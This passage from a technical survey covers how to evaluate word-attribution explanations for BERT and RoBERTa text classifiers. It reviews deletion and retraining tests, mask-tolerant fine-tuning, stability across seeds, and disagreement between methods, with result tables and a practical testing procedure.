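| MultiRC | 0.029 (0.081) | 0.036 (0.052) | 0.077 (0.064) | 0.213 (−0.079) |
| e-SNLI | 0.081 (0.487) | 0.105 (0.583) | 0.180 (0.472) | 0.437 (0.389) |

On FEVER, attention had a sufficiency of 0.122, the same as random scores. On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than random words did. LIME had the best value in every row.

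### Faithfulness and human agreement come apart

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested a BERT classifier without the added LSTM. They compared it with an LSTM and a CNN (a network that scans short windows of words) on e-SNLI, film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and tweet sentiment. They trained five copies of each model with different random seeds.

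They evaluated each attribution method on five properties: faithfulness, agreement with human highlights, how well the scores predict the model's confidence, and whether similar internal activations come with similar explanations, tested separately across models and across texts. To measure faithfulness, they masked 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, starting with the highest scores, and computed the area under the curve of the model's F1 score. A good ranking lowers F1 early, so a smaller area is better. Agreement is the mean average precision with which the scores rank the highlighted tokens above the others, so higher is better.

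| Method on BERT | e-SNLI: area | e-SNLI: agreement | Reviews: area | Reviews: agreement | Tweets: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.05 | 0.297 | 49.26 | 0.079 | 56.45 |
| Gradient norm | 38.01 | 0.615 | 49.05 | 0.188 | 39.29 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.05 | 0.624 | 50.22 | 0.193 | 37.04 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 56.98 | 0.356 | 64.47 | 0.118 | 55.52 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 0.537 | 69.00 | 0.091 | 52.23 |
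| LIME | 48.14 | 0.465 | 59.04 | 0.127 | 42.17 |

The table leaves out Shapley sampling because its published area for e-SNLI is identical to the random one, including the standard deviation, which suggests a copying error.

On e-SNLI, occlusion agreed with people far better than random scores did, but was only about as faithful. LIME agreed with people less than occlusion did, but was more faithful. On film reviews, the gradient norm's agreement with people was more than twice the random level, yet masking its top words did no more damage than masking random ones. Someone who judged these maps by eye would therefore have chosen badly in both cases. However, the norm-based methods led on both agreement and faithfulness for e-SNLI, so the two properties are not opposites.

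No method clearly beat random scores on the film reviews. The standard deviation for the gradient norm was 9.16, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage. Long reviews also repeat their verdict, so a classifier can still predict it after the first 10% or 20% of the tokens are deleted.

In Atanasova and colleagues' test on e-SNLI, the mean gradient did as well as the norm, with an area of 37.98. This seems to contradict Bastings and colleagues, who found that averaging a gradient's entries worked badly. But the software may have taken absolute values before averaging, which would make the mean proportional to the L1 norm. Atanasova and colleagues' results for guided backpropagation support this. Guided backpropagation changes gradients only at an activation function called ReLU, which BERT's layers do not use, so it should match the plain gradient. It does with the L2 norm, where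 its area is 38.01, but with the mean its area is 53.43.

### The problem of texts with holes

Like occlusion, LIME and SHAP, a deletion test gives the classifier unfamiliar, incomplete texts. A fall in probability may therefore result from the strangeness of the input rather than the importance of the deleted words.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that this usual version of the objection is too weak. For one trained model, removing the words must have caused the fall, because nothing else changed. Their own objection is that people take an explanation to describe what the model learned from its data about the words, but the model's response to unfamiliar input also depends on its random seed and training settings.

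Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Each input is one word, so masking it always leaves only [MASK], and every explanation depends on the model's output for [MASK]. The training data contain no information about that output. Suppose two copies of the model both give "awful" a 0.97 probability of being negative, but one gives [MASK] a probability of 0.60 and the other 0.20 (invented numbers). Comprehensiveness is then 0.37 for the first copy and 0.77 for the second, although both may have learned the same thing about every word in the dictionary.

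How words are removed also affects the model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on SNLI and SST2, then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five ways. Replacing the tokens with [MASK], or blocking all attention to them, hurt accuracy least. For BERT on SST2, setting their embeddings to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than using [MASK]. For RoBERTa on SST2, cutting the tokens out was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. Averaging predictions over replacements from a language model was often more than ten points worse than the best method.

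Their remedy is to train on incomplete texts. Each batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods.

Comprehensiveness changed considerably in the following results for BERT, which are in percentage points. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best on the test itself.

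| Dataset and method | Ordinary training | Training on incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, integrated gradients | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| SNLI, random search | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| BoolQ, random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |

On BoolQ, LIME did worse than random search with ordinary training and better with the new training, although the uncertainty in both comparisons is large. The lower scores do not mean that the explanations became worse. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

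### Retraining after each deletion

An earlier remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019. It removes the supposedly important parts from the training data as well as the test data, then trains a new model. Because the new model has trained on incomplete inputs, poor performance should mean that the missing parts carried information. Like other deletion tests, ROAR compares the result with that of random removal.

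Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, point out that redundant words can make a good explanation score badly. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a method may correctly rank "great" first, but once "great" is removed, the retrained model can learn from "liked" and perform just as well. Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, uses it to compute new scores and then masks another 10%. "Liked" should then rank highly in the second round.

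They summarise the result as the area between the random curve and the method's curve, divided by the area between the random curve and the performance on fully masked texts. If accuracy averages 80% with random masking and 70% with the method's masking, and is 50% with everything masked, the score is (80 − 70) / (80 − 50), or 33%. A score of zero or less means the method did no better than random masking. The table gives scores in per cent for RoBERTa-base, averaged over five seeds. The diabetes task uses hospital notes, and the bAbI tasks are artificial reading puzzles.

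| Dataset | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients did best on the two sentiment datasets and SNLI, and worst on the rest, even though it needs about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Its score also depended on the model. On SNLI, it scored 56.7% for RoBERTa and −13.9% for a BiLSTM. Madsen, Meade and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that developers have to test the methods on their own model and task.

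Retraining is also flawed, because the masking can reveal the label. If "bad" is important for negative reviews, the method masks it there but leaves it in positive ones. A new model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Such leaks make a method look less faithful than it is.

More seriously, the retrained models are not the one that made the original prediction. The original RoBERTa may have relied on "great", for example, and a retrained one on "liked". Madsen, Meade and colleagues accept that their test evaluates an architecture on a task, not a particular fine-tuned model. The test can help a developer choose an explanation method before training a classifier, but it cannot show whether an explanation of an existing classifier is correct.

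### Fine-tuning a model to accept masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid repeated retraining with an approach close to that of Hase and colleagues. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of tokens at random. This trains a single RoBERTa model to classify both complete and masked texts.

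In tests on 16 datasets, this did not lower performance on complete texts, though training sometimes took about twice as many passes through the data, and RoBERTa-large failed to converge in some runs on two bAbI tasks. On fully masked texts, an ordinary fine-tuned model did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the mask-tolerant models did as well as that guess. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also compared the models' internal vectors on texts masked by each attribution method with those on randomly masked validation texts. Only mask-tolerant models consistently passed this statistical check. Passing does not prove that the inputs are familiar to the model, though failing would have been a clear warning that they were not.

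The deletion test masks 10% of the tokens at a time and recomputes the scores after each step, without retraining. The table shows how many percentage points performance fell below the random-masking curve, averaged over all masking levels. "Signed" methods rank tokens by how much they support the class, and "unsigned" methods rank them by the size of the score alone.

| Method on mask-tolerant RoBERTa-base | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
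|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient times input, unsigned | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Occlusion, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

On these two datasets, much of occlusion's lead over the gradient norm comes from using the sign, which supports a weaker claim than Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's conclusion that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful. A signed method first masks the words that support the prediction and leaves those that oppose it, which can push the model to the opposite label. Without the sign, occlusion was only 4.4 points ahead of the gradient norm on SST2 and level with it on bAbI-2. Signed integrated gradients also matched signed occlusion on bAbI-2.

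If the developer also uses the mask-tolerant RoBERTa to make predictions, the test explains the model that makes them, which is an advantage over ROAR. But if an ordinary classifier is already in use, the mask-tolerant version is a different model, and its explanations don't describe the original classifier. Developers also can't measure how much the new training improved the explanations, because the deletion test is unreliable on the ordinary model.

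### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs published a more general account of what such tests require. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call a set of scores faithful, for a given kind of intervention such as masking, under two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within a stated tolerance.
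- **Validity.** The model's training included such interventions or explicitly prepared the model for them.

By this standard, occlusion and SHAP lack validity on an ordinary BERT classifier, because it was not fine-tuned on masked texts. Gradients are not guaranteed to agree with the effect of removing a word, because they describe only tiny changes. They may still predict that effect if the model is close to linear over the distance involved, but this needs to be checked. Mask-tolerant fine-tuning makes masking valid, but agreement still has to be tested.

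Agreement is also stricter than a deletion test because it depends on the size of the scores, not just their ranking. In the example with a comprehensiveness of 0.55, if the scores for the marked words add up to 0.50, their total is 0.05 less than the observed fall. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the ranking or the result of the deletion test, but the predicted fall would be 5, and a probability cannot fall by more than 1. A gradient norm is not an estimate of the fall, so it can pass a deletion test but cannot be tested for agreement.

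These conditions help show what a test has established, but they are not neutral between the methods. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues present them alongside their own language model, whose training includes masking, and define a token's importance as the change in output when a mask replaces it, which is occlusion. Occlusion satisfies agreement for single tokens by definition, but not for groups. For example, when either "brilliant" or "moving" is enough to produce the same output, occlusion gives each word a score of 0, which wrongly implies that masking both changes nothing.

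### When the test repeats the method

A deletion test is close to occlusion with several words at once, which partly explains why occlusion does well on it. The beam search in the last table optimizes the test result directly by looking for the masking order that lowers performance most, so its high score shows that the search worked. Search can also do well without any theory of importance. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons by trying many sets of words and keeping the best.

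A search directly finds the words that change the prediction when masked, so it works well for someone who wants to know which words those are. The argument becomes circular when the same result is used as evidence that occlusion follows the model's reasoning better than gradients do.

Removal-based methods do not always do best on these tests. In Atanasova and colleagues' test, occlusion was close to random on e-SNLI, while the gradient norm did well. Their occlusion replaced tokens with a zero value, but their test replaced them with a mask token, and these two forms of removal may have very different effects on an ordinary BERT classifier. Hase and colleagues found that plain gradients did much worse than LIME, but they summed each gradient's entries, which ranks tokens exactly as the mean does. Their result is therefore not evidence against the gradient norm.

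A fairer comparison uses a test unlike any of the methods being compared, such as a planted shortcut, or replaces the marked words with other real words. Agreement between several such tests is more convincing than a large margin on one.

### Running the test

A developer can run a deletion test on an existing BERT or RoBERTa classifier as follows:

1. Choose the output, the cut-offs and the way of removing words before looking at any results. [MASK] and blocked attention are the safest starting points. Leave special tokens in place, and remove all the pieces of a word together.
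2. Draw a few hundred texts that played no part in choosing the attribution method or its settings. Hase and colleagues used 500 per dataset.
3. For each text, record the probability of the predicted class. At every cut-off, run the model without the top words and then with only the top words.
4. Repeat step 3 with at least ten sets of random scores per text.
5. Subtract the random result from the method's result for each text. Average the differences, and resample the texts to obtain a confidence interval.
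6. Repeat the test with a second way of removing words. If the order of the methods changes, the result depends on the removal.
7. If a mask-tolerant classifier is an acceptable replacement, fine-tune one and test it too, using several seeds.

With five cut-offs and ten random repetitions, steps 3 and 4 take 111 model runs per text, or 55,500 for 500 texts. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attribution results, on the principle that scores are meaningful only with the assumptions behind them. For a deletion test, those assumptions include what replaces the deleted words, the cut-offs and whether the scores were signed.

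Random scores are easy to beat, and some methods can do so even on an untrained classifier. Most words in a review are ones like "the" and "of", so any method that favours adjectives is likely to do better than random. A harder control is to rank the words without using the classifier, for example by their rarity or with a sentiment dictionary. If the attribution method does no better than the dictionary, the test gives no reason to think the method's scores contain information about this particular model.

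The average over 500 texts also does not show whether the explanation of any one text is correct. For a single review, the developer can compare the effect of deleting the marked words with the effect of deleting, say, 200 random sets of the same size. If deleting the marked words lowers the probability by 0.55 and deleting any of 30 random sets lowers it at least as much, the marked words are no better supported than those 30 sets as the reason for the prediction.

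## Checking whether scores hold across seeds, methods and models

A deletion test covers one classifier and one attribution method at a time. A review's attribution scores may still change when a developer retrains the classifier with another random seed or switches from gradients to SHAP. How much this matters depends on whether the scores are meant to describe one fine-tuned model or what BERT generally learns from the data.

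### Two trained models and one with random top layers

Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and smaller "distilled" versions of both on four datasets: SST2, IMDB, financial headlines labelled by sentiment, and biographies labelled by profession. In each case, they trained two models that differed only in the initial random values of the layers above the pretrained encoder. They also made a third, "untrained" model by resetting those layers in the first model to new random values.

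They measured infidelity, the percentage of tokens that must be removed, starting with the highest scores, before the predicted class changes. They replaced each removed token with the unknown token. If the prediction flips after 4 of 20 tokens, infidelity is 20%, and lower is better. Unlike comprehensiveness, infidelity is unaffected by a fall in probability that leaves the class unchanged. The table gives infidelity for BERT on SST2.

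| Scores | Trained model | Random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 50 | 42 |
| SmoothGrad | 46 | 41 |
| Integrated gradients | 38 | 43 |
| SHAP | 22 | 26 |
| Random scores | 61 | 49 |

Every method beat random scores on both models, so beating them does not show that a map depends on what the top layers learned. The margin over random scores is more informative. When the top layers were random, it shrank from 23 points to 6 for integrated gradients and from 39 to 23 for SHAP, but only from 11 to 7 for the gradient norm.

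All the gradient methods in the table use the L2 norm to reduce each token's vector to a single score. Using a dot product with the embedding instead raised infidelity on the trained model to 62% for plain gradients and 71% for integrated gradients, no better than random. This agrees with Bastings and colleagues' finding that the choice of reduction can matter as much as the method.

Zafar and colleagues then compared the top 25% of tokens in each pair of models, using only texts on which both models predicted the same class. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. For example, two trained models both classified a film review containing the phrase "deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. One model's top six tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", while the other's included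 "heart" and "suspense". The lists shared only "at" and "yarn" out of ten distinct tokens, so the similarity was 2/10, or 20%.

The averages over all sixteen combinations of model and dataset were much higher:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and "untrained" model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

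Two random lists of this length would have a similarity of about 14%. A similarity of 68% means that the lists share about four-fifths of their tokens, so the maps of two trained models had much in common. For RoBERTa, integrated gradients did worse than the average suggests, with similarities between 35% and 51%.

Surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that, by gradient norm, a trained classifier resembled one with random top layers as closely as it resembled another trained classifier. For a headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, the two models had the same top eight tokens, including the comma, the full stop and "friday". On average, only SHAP clearly separated the pairs of trained classifiers from the other pairs.

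### What the "untrained" model had already learned

In the "untrained" model, only the layers above the encoder were untrained. Zafar and colleagues left the encoder, which contains nearly all of BERT's parameters, as it was in the first trained model, including any layers that fine-tuning had changed. The trained and "untrained" models therefore shared every encoder weight, whereas the two trained models shared only a starting point. A large overlap between the trained and "untrained" models is expected, so it does not show that gradient maps ignore what BERT has learned. Showing this would require randomising the encoder too, which Zafar and colleagues leave to future work.

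The "untrained" BERT had an accuracy of 21% on SST2, a task with two classes. Swapping the two labels would have raised this to 79%, which confirms that the random layers had preserved much of the encoder's information about sentiment but mostly mapped it to the wrong label.

This may also explain part of SHAP's advantage in the test. SHAP scores, unlike gradient norms, change sign when the classes swap, so if Zafar and colleagues ranked the signed scores, the top words for one model could be the bottom words for the other.

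### Whether equal predictions require equal explanations

The two trained BERT models gave the same prediction for 94% of SST2 texts, and the two RoBERTa models did so for 96%. Zafar and colleagues call such pairs almost functionally equivalent and treat differences between the paired models' attribution maps as a failure of the attribution methods.

One answer is that equal models must have equal explanations, which follows from the first of Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposes a similar axiom, implementation invariance, but limits it to networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. Gradients satisfy this axiom automatically because they depend only on the function a network computes. Since the two BERT models' gradient maps differ, the models must compute different functions, and the differences are not evidence that the methods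 break the axiom.

On another view, models that agree only on the available texts may need different explanations. Two invented classifiers illustrate this. The logit difference in favour of "positive" is 3b + m − 2 in classifier A and b + 3m − 2 in classifier B, where b is 1 if "brilliant" is present and m is 1 if "moving" is present.

| Words in the review | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
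| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | −2 | −2 |
| Only "brilliant" | 1 | −1 |

If every test review contains both words or neither, classifiers A and B agree on the whole test set. A faithful explanation should still give "brilliant" a score three times as high as "moving" in A and a third as high in B. A method that gives both classifiers the same scores is wrong about at least one of them.

The second answer is the relevant one for fine-tuned classifiers because nobody can check all inputs. For gradient methods, "all inputs" would include embeddings that lie between those of real words, so two classifiers could agree on every possible text and still have different gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues found in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) that a developer can make a BERT classifier's gradients misleading while barely changing its predictions.

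A change in the scores after retraining may therefore mean either that the method is unstable or that the new model works differently. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, warn that evaluations of attribution scores often contain overlooked gaps in logic, which lead to unfair comparisons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that agree on a prediction can still have conflicting attributions. It proposes a reliability score that measures how consistent an explanation is across such models.

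### When seeds matter most

Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy may cause some of the variation, because two equally accurate models can rely on different words of praise. Experiments with a single decisive word support this explanation but do not test it directly.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a model for each dataset, changing only the seed, which controlled the order of the training data, dropout and the initial values of the classification layer. They used RoBERTa-base for English texts. In the simplest task, 10,000 ten-word sentences came in two versions, one with "John" and the other with "James". Every copy classified the test sentences perfectly.

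Loncour and colleagues explained the predictions by relevance propagation and measured stability as follows:

1. Select 100 copies with equivalent accuracy, and texts that all of them classify the same way.
2. For one text, compute the token scores in every copy.
3. Leave out one copy and average the scores of the others.
4. Correlate the omitted copy's scores with that average.
5. Repeat for every copy and average the correlations.

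Stability was close to a perfect 1, and the scores highlighted the name. Shuffling the words in each sentence lowered stability only slightly. But when a random word replaced "James" in the second class, stability for that class fell to about 0.7. Only the absence of "John" now identified that class, and no saliency map can highlight a missing word.

A model's correlation with an average is also higher than its correlation with another individual model. If the copies differ from a common pattern by independent noise, a correlation of 0.7 with the average implies a correlation of about 0.49 (0.7²) between any two of them. A developer who retrained once and compared the maps would see the lower figure.

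Among the natural texts, explanations were more stable for astrophysics and number theory abstracts than for French news and opinion articles. RoBERTa separated the two kinds of abstract with 99.8% accuracy, while a French relative of RoBERTa separated the two kinds of article with about 96%. Loncour and colleagues think the abstracts' distinctive vocabulary explains the difference in stability. But the articles were also more than twice as long and in another language, so this comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

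Relevance propagation may itself contribute to the variation, because it can give different explanations for two models that compute the same function. However, the near-perfect result for "John" suggests that this effect was small, at least in an easy task.

Retraining also combines several kinds of randomness. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates them in its study of the "Rashomon effect", in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Random initial weights often made accuracy vary more than dropout or data order did. The paper also finds no simple relationship between how much the models' predictions differ and how much the basis for their decisions differs. A developer therefore cannot infer from stable predictions that the explanations are stable too.

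### Preferences in data without a pattern

Researchers can also study seeds and methods by giving the models nothing to learn, as Kamp and colleagues did in their December 2025 tests with random labels. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT with ten seeds each on three datasets. One contained the 20-token strings of full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and the third shuffled a set of distinct punctuation marks. They applied six methods: LIME, Partition SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and versions of those two gradient methods multiplied by the input.

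For each method, they recorded the position of the highest-scoring token in each of 1,000 test strings and pooled the results over the ten seeds. Position bias is the distance between this distribution and an even spread over the 20 positions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Lexical bias is the same distance computed over token types instead of positions.

| Measure | Noun, article, full stop | Full stops and commas | Distinct punctuation |
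|---|---|---|---|
| Position, BERT, plain gradient | .39 | .53 | .44 |
| Position, BERT, integrated gradients | .15 | .11 | .23 |
| Position, BERT, average of six methods | .21 | .31 | .30 |
| Position, ModernBERT, average | .15 | .31 | .06 |
| Lexical, BERT, average | .05 | .04 | .19 |
| Lexical, ModernBERT, average | .15 | .06 | .29 |

ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two datasets and the same on the third, but more lexical bias on all three, so the newer model is not easier to explain in every respect. Some results were also far from the average. For example, the plain gradient's position bias in ModernBERT reached .66 on full stops and commas. The patterns varied between seeds by more than chance would explain, so a developer who tests only one fine-tuned copy may see a preference that another copy lacks.

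Kamp and colleagues also found that, in all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose choices of position differed most from the others' was the most biased. They cautiously suggest that an outlier among explanations is more likely to be unreliable. But part of this result follows from the arithmetic. If five methods choose positions almost evenly, the sixth method's distance from them nearly equals its distance from an even spread. With real text, where the correct distribution is unknown, five methods could share a bias and make the sixth look like the outlier.

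They then checked whether deletion metrics would reveal the plain gradient's bias. On the punctuation data, its sufficiency and comprehensiveness both rounded to zero. The other methods' values were also close to zero, between −.07 and .01, so the metrics did not distinguish the biased method from the rest. The models had learned no rule, and their probabilities hardly changed whichever tokens were removed. Such low values therefore reflect the model more than the explanation. The paper's formulas define the two metrics in the usual way, but its prose swaps them, so the signs are best interpreted using the formulas.

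A second experiment used English sentences with and without a causal relation. Each input combined three sentences of the same kind, and each trio appeared in all six orders. If one sentence in a trio contains the strongest signal, it appears equally often in first, second and third place, so the top token should fall in each place equally often. Both models had F1 scores above .98.

In BERT, the top tokens fell in the last sentence slightly too often, especially for inputs without a causal relation. ModernBERT was less biased overall, but its bias for causal inputs ranged from .01 with LIME to .11 with Partition SHAP. For BERT, LIME mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken", while for ModernBERT, integrated gradients also picked punctuation, articles and topic words such as "climate".

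The biases were much smaller here than with random labels, which is reassuring for classifiers that have learned their task. The experiment still cannot fully separate the method's bias from the model's, because BERT may actually rely slightly more on the last of three equally good sentences.

### When methods disagree about one model

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared methods applied to the same model, using DistilBERT and a BiLSTM. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Besides LIME and integrated gradients, the table includes DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Grad-SHAP approximates SHAP using a method based on integrated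 gradients, and Deep-SHAP uses one based on DeepLIFT.

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST2 | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.105 | 0.286 | 0.654 | 0.497 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.733 | 0.868 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.550 | 0.499 | 0.941 | 0.971 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.109 | 0.042 | 0.702 | 0.806 |

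For DistilBERT on IMDB, LIME and integrated gradients ordered only about 55% of token pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Even the two versions of SHAP hardly agreed. Agreement was much higher for the BiLSTM on the same reviews, which suggests that the disagreement is partly due to the transformer and not just the methods. On tasks with pairs of sentences, agreement was lower for the BiLSTM too.

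A low τ can exaggerate the disagreement between methods, however. Suppose two methods rank the same two words first and second in a 20-token sentence but order the other 18 at random. Only 37 of the 190 pairs are certain to agree, so τ averages 0.19, even though the two maps would look nearly the same to a reader. Neely and colleagues show an example from SST2 in which most methods highlighted "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01.

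Methods can also legitimately disagree on some scores because they define importance differently. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of min(x₁, x₂) with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output rises only when both are present. Both sets of scores add up to the change in output, and the paper calls the choice between them "somewhat subjective".

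Neely and colleagues reject the practice of judging a new method by its correlation with an established one, as Jain and Wallace had done for attention, because there is no good reason to treat any method as the reference. Their alternative, to try several methods and have people check which explanations fit their intuition, is less convincing because it measures plausibility. It would favour an attribution map that hides the model's use of a shortcut over one that reveals it.

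Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, so the paper defines separate measures for these. Suppose one method's top three words are "brilliant" (+), "moving" (+) and "slow" (−), and another's are "brilliant" (+), "slow" (+) and "moving" (+). The methods agree on which words are in the top three, but disagree on the order of "moving" and "slow" and on the sign of "slow".

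- **Feature agreement** is 3/3, because the words are the same.
- **Rank agreement** is 1/3, because only "brilliant" has the same position.
- **Sign agreement** is 2/3, because the methods disagree about the direction of "slow".
- **Signed rank agreement** is 1/3, because only "brilliant" matches in both position and sign.

Two further measures compare how methods order a set of features chosen by the user. For text, Krishna and colleagues tested an LSTM news-topic classifier, not BERT. With the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They interpreted this as disagreement about more than 90% of the top words, but a word ranked fourth by one method and fifth by another also counts as a mismatch. Feature agreement between plain gradients and gradient times input was 0.61, which suggests much less disagreement.

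In one study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which one they would trust. In 86% of the responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A developer with access to a BERT classifier can instead replace the words on which the explanations disagree and rerun the model to see whether the prediction changes, though this does not show which method is right in general.

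### Small changes to the text

Robustness tests keep the model and the method fixed and change the input slightly. A method passes if its explanation hardly changes when the predicted label stays the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the model's output can change a lot even when the label doesn't. In an invented example, replacing a word with a synonym lowers the logit for "positive" from 4.0 to 0.3 without changing the predicted class. A faithful explanation should change too, but an ordinary robustness test would penalise the method for that change.

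Their December 2025 proposal compares an input x only with inputs x′ that satisfy two conditions:

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ,

where F is the logit of the predicted class, and δ and ρ are limits on the change in the output and the input. The robustness score is the average distance between the attribution scores of x and those of such inputs, so lower is better. Kiourti and colleagues trained a separate image generator for every input to produce suitable variants. They tested the idea on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, but not on text.

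The new score ranked the attribution methods in the same order for well-trained and poorly trained networks, while older robustness measures did not. This supports the aim of judging the method separately from the model. But the experiments used a deliberately high δ, which let the logit vary widely as long as the class stayed the same, so the condition that distinguishes the proposal was weak in practice.

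A method can also be robust without being faithful to the model. For example, a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly robust but useless as an explanation. In one comparison, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, a measure of how well scores predict the effect of removing parts of the input.

Applying the proposal to BERT would require a different way of finding similar inputs, because a text cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. A developer could collect synonym swaps that preserve the meaning, keep those that barely change the logit, and compare the scores of the words that both versions share. Large differences would be worth investigating, although BERT can give two texts the same logit for different reasons.

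## Going from a highlighted word to a confirmed finding: case studies

An attribution score that survives a new seed and a second method still describes one word in one text. Developers usually want to know something more general, such as whether a hate-speech classifier reacts to the word "Muslim" regardless of what the rest of a post says. Getting from scores to a claim like that takes five steps:

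1. Collect scores over many examples and note which words repeatedly rank near the top.
2. State a hypothesis about the model, along with its rivals. If "not" scores highly, the model may be following the word itself, or it may be interpreting the negated sentence correctly.
3. Build inputs for which the hypothesis and its rivals imply different predictions.
4. Run the model on these inputs and on a control set.
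5. If the training data taught the model the pattern, change the data or the training, retrain, and repeat step 4 with new inputs.

Steps 3 and 4 provide the evidence, and they work equally well if the hypothesis did not come from attribution. The first two cases below began with patterns in the data and used no token scores.

### The word "not" in arguments

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large to complete arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants (statements that could connect the reason to the claim). In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

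The best of 20 BERT runs reached 77% accuracy and the median run 71.2%, compared with 79.8% for people without training in the task. This was suspiciously good, because the training set had only 1,210 items and the task seems to require knowledge of things like monopolies and search engines. Niven and Kao therefore looked at the items that BERT classified correctly in run after run. They noticed that BERT relied on certain words in the warrants, especially "not".

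They describe such a cue with two numbers. Coverage is the share of items in which the word occurs in only one of the two warrants, and productivity is the share of those items in which that warrant is correct. Over the whole dataset, "not" has a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Picking the warrant with "not" and guessing on the other items would thus give an accuracy of

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57%.

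On the test set alone, productivity is only 52%, and the same rule gives about 52% accuracy, so "not" alone cannot explain an accuracy of 77%. Niven and Kao also found other cues, mostly common words such as "is", "do" and "are".

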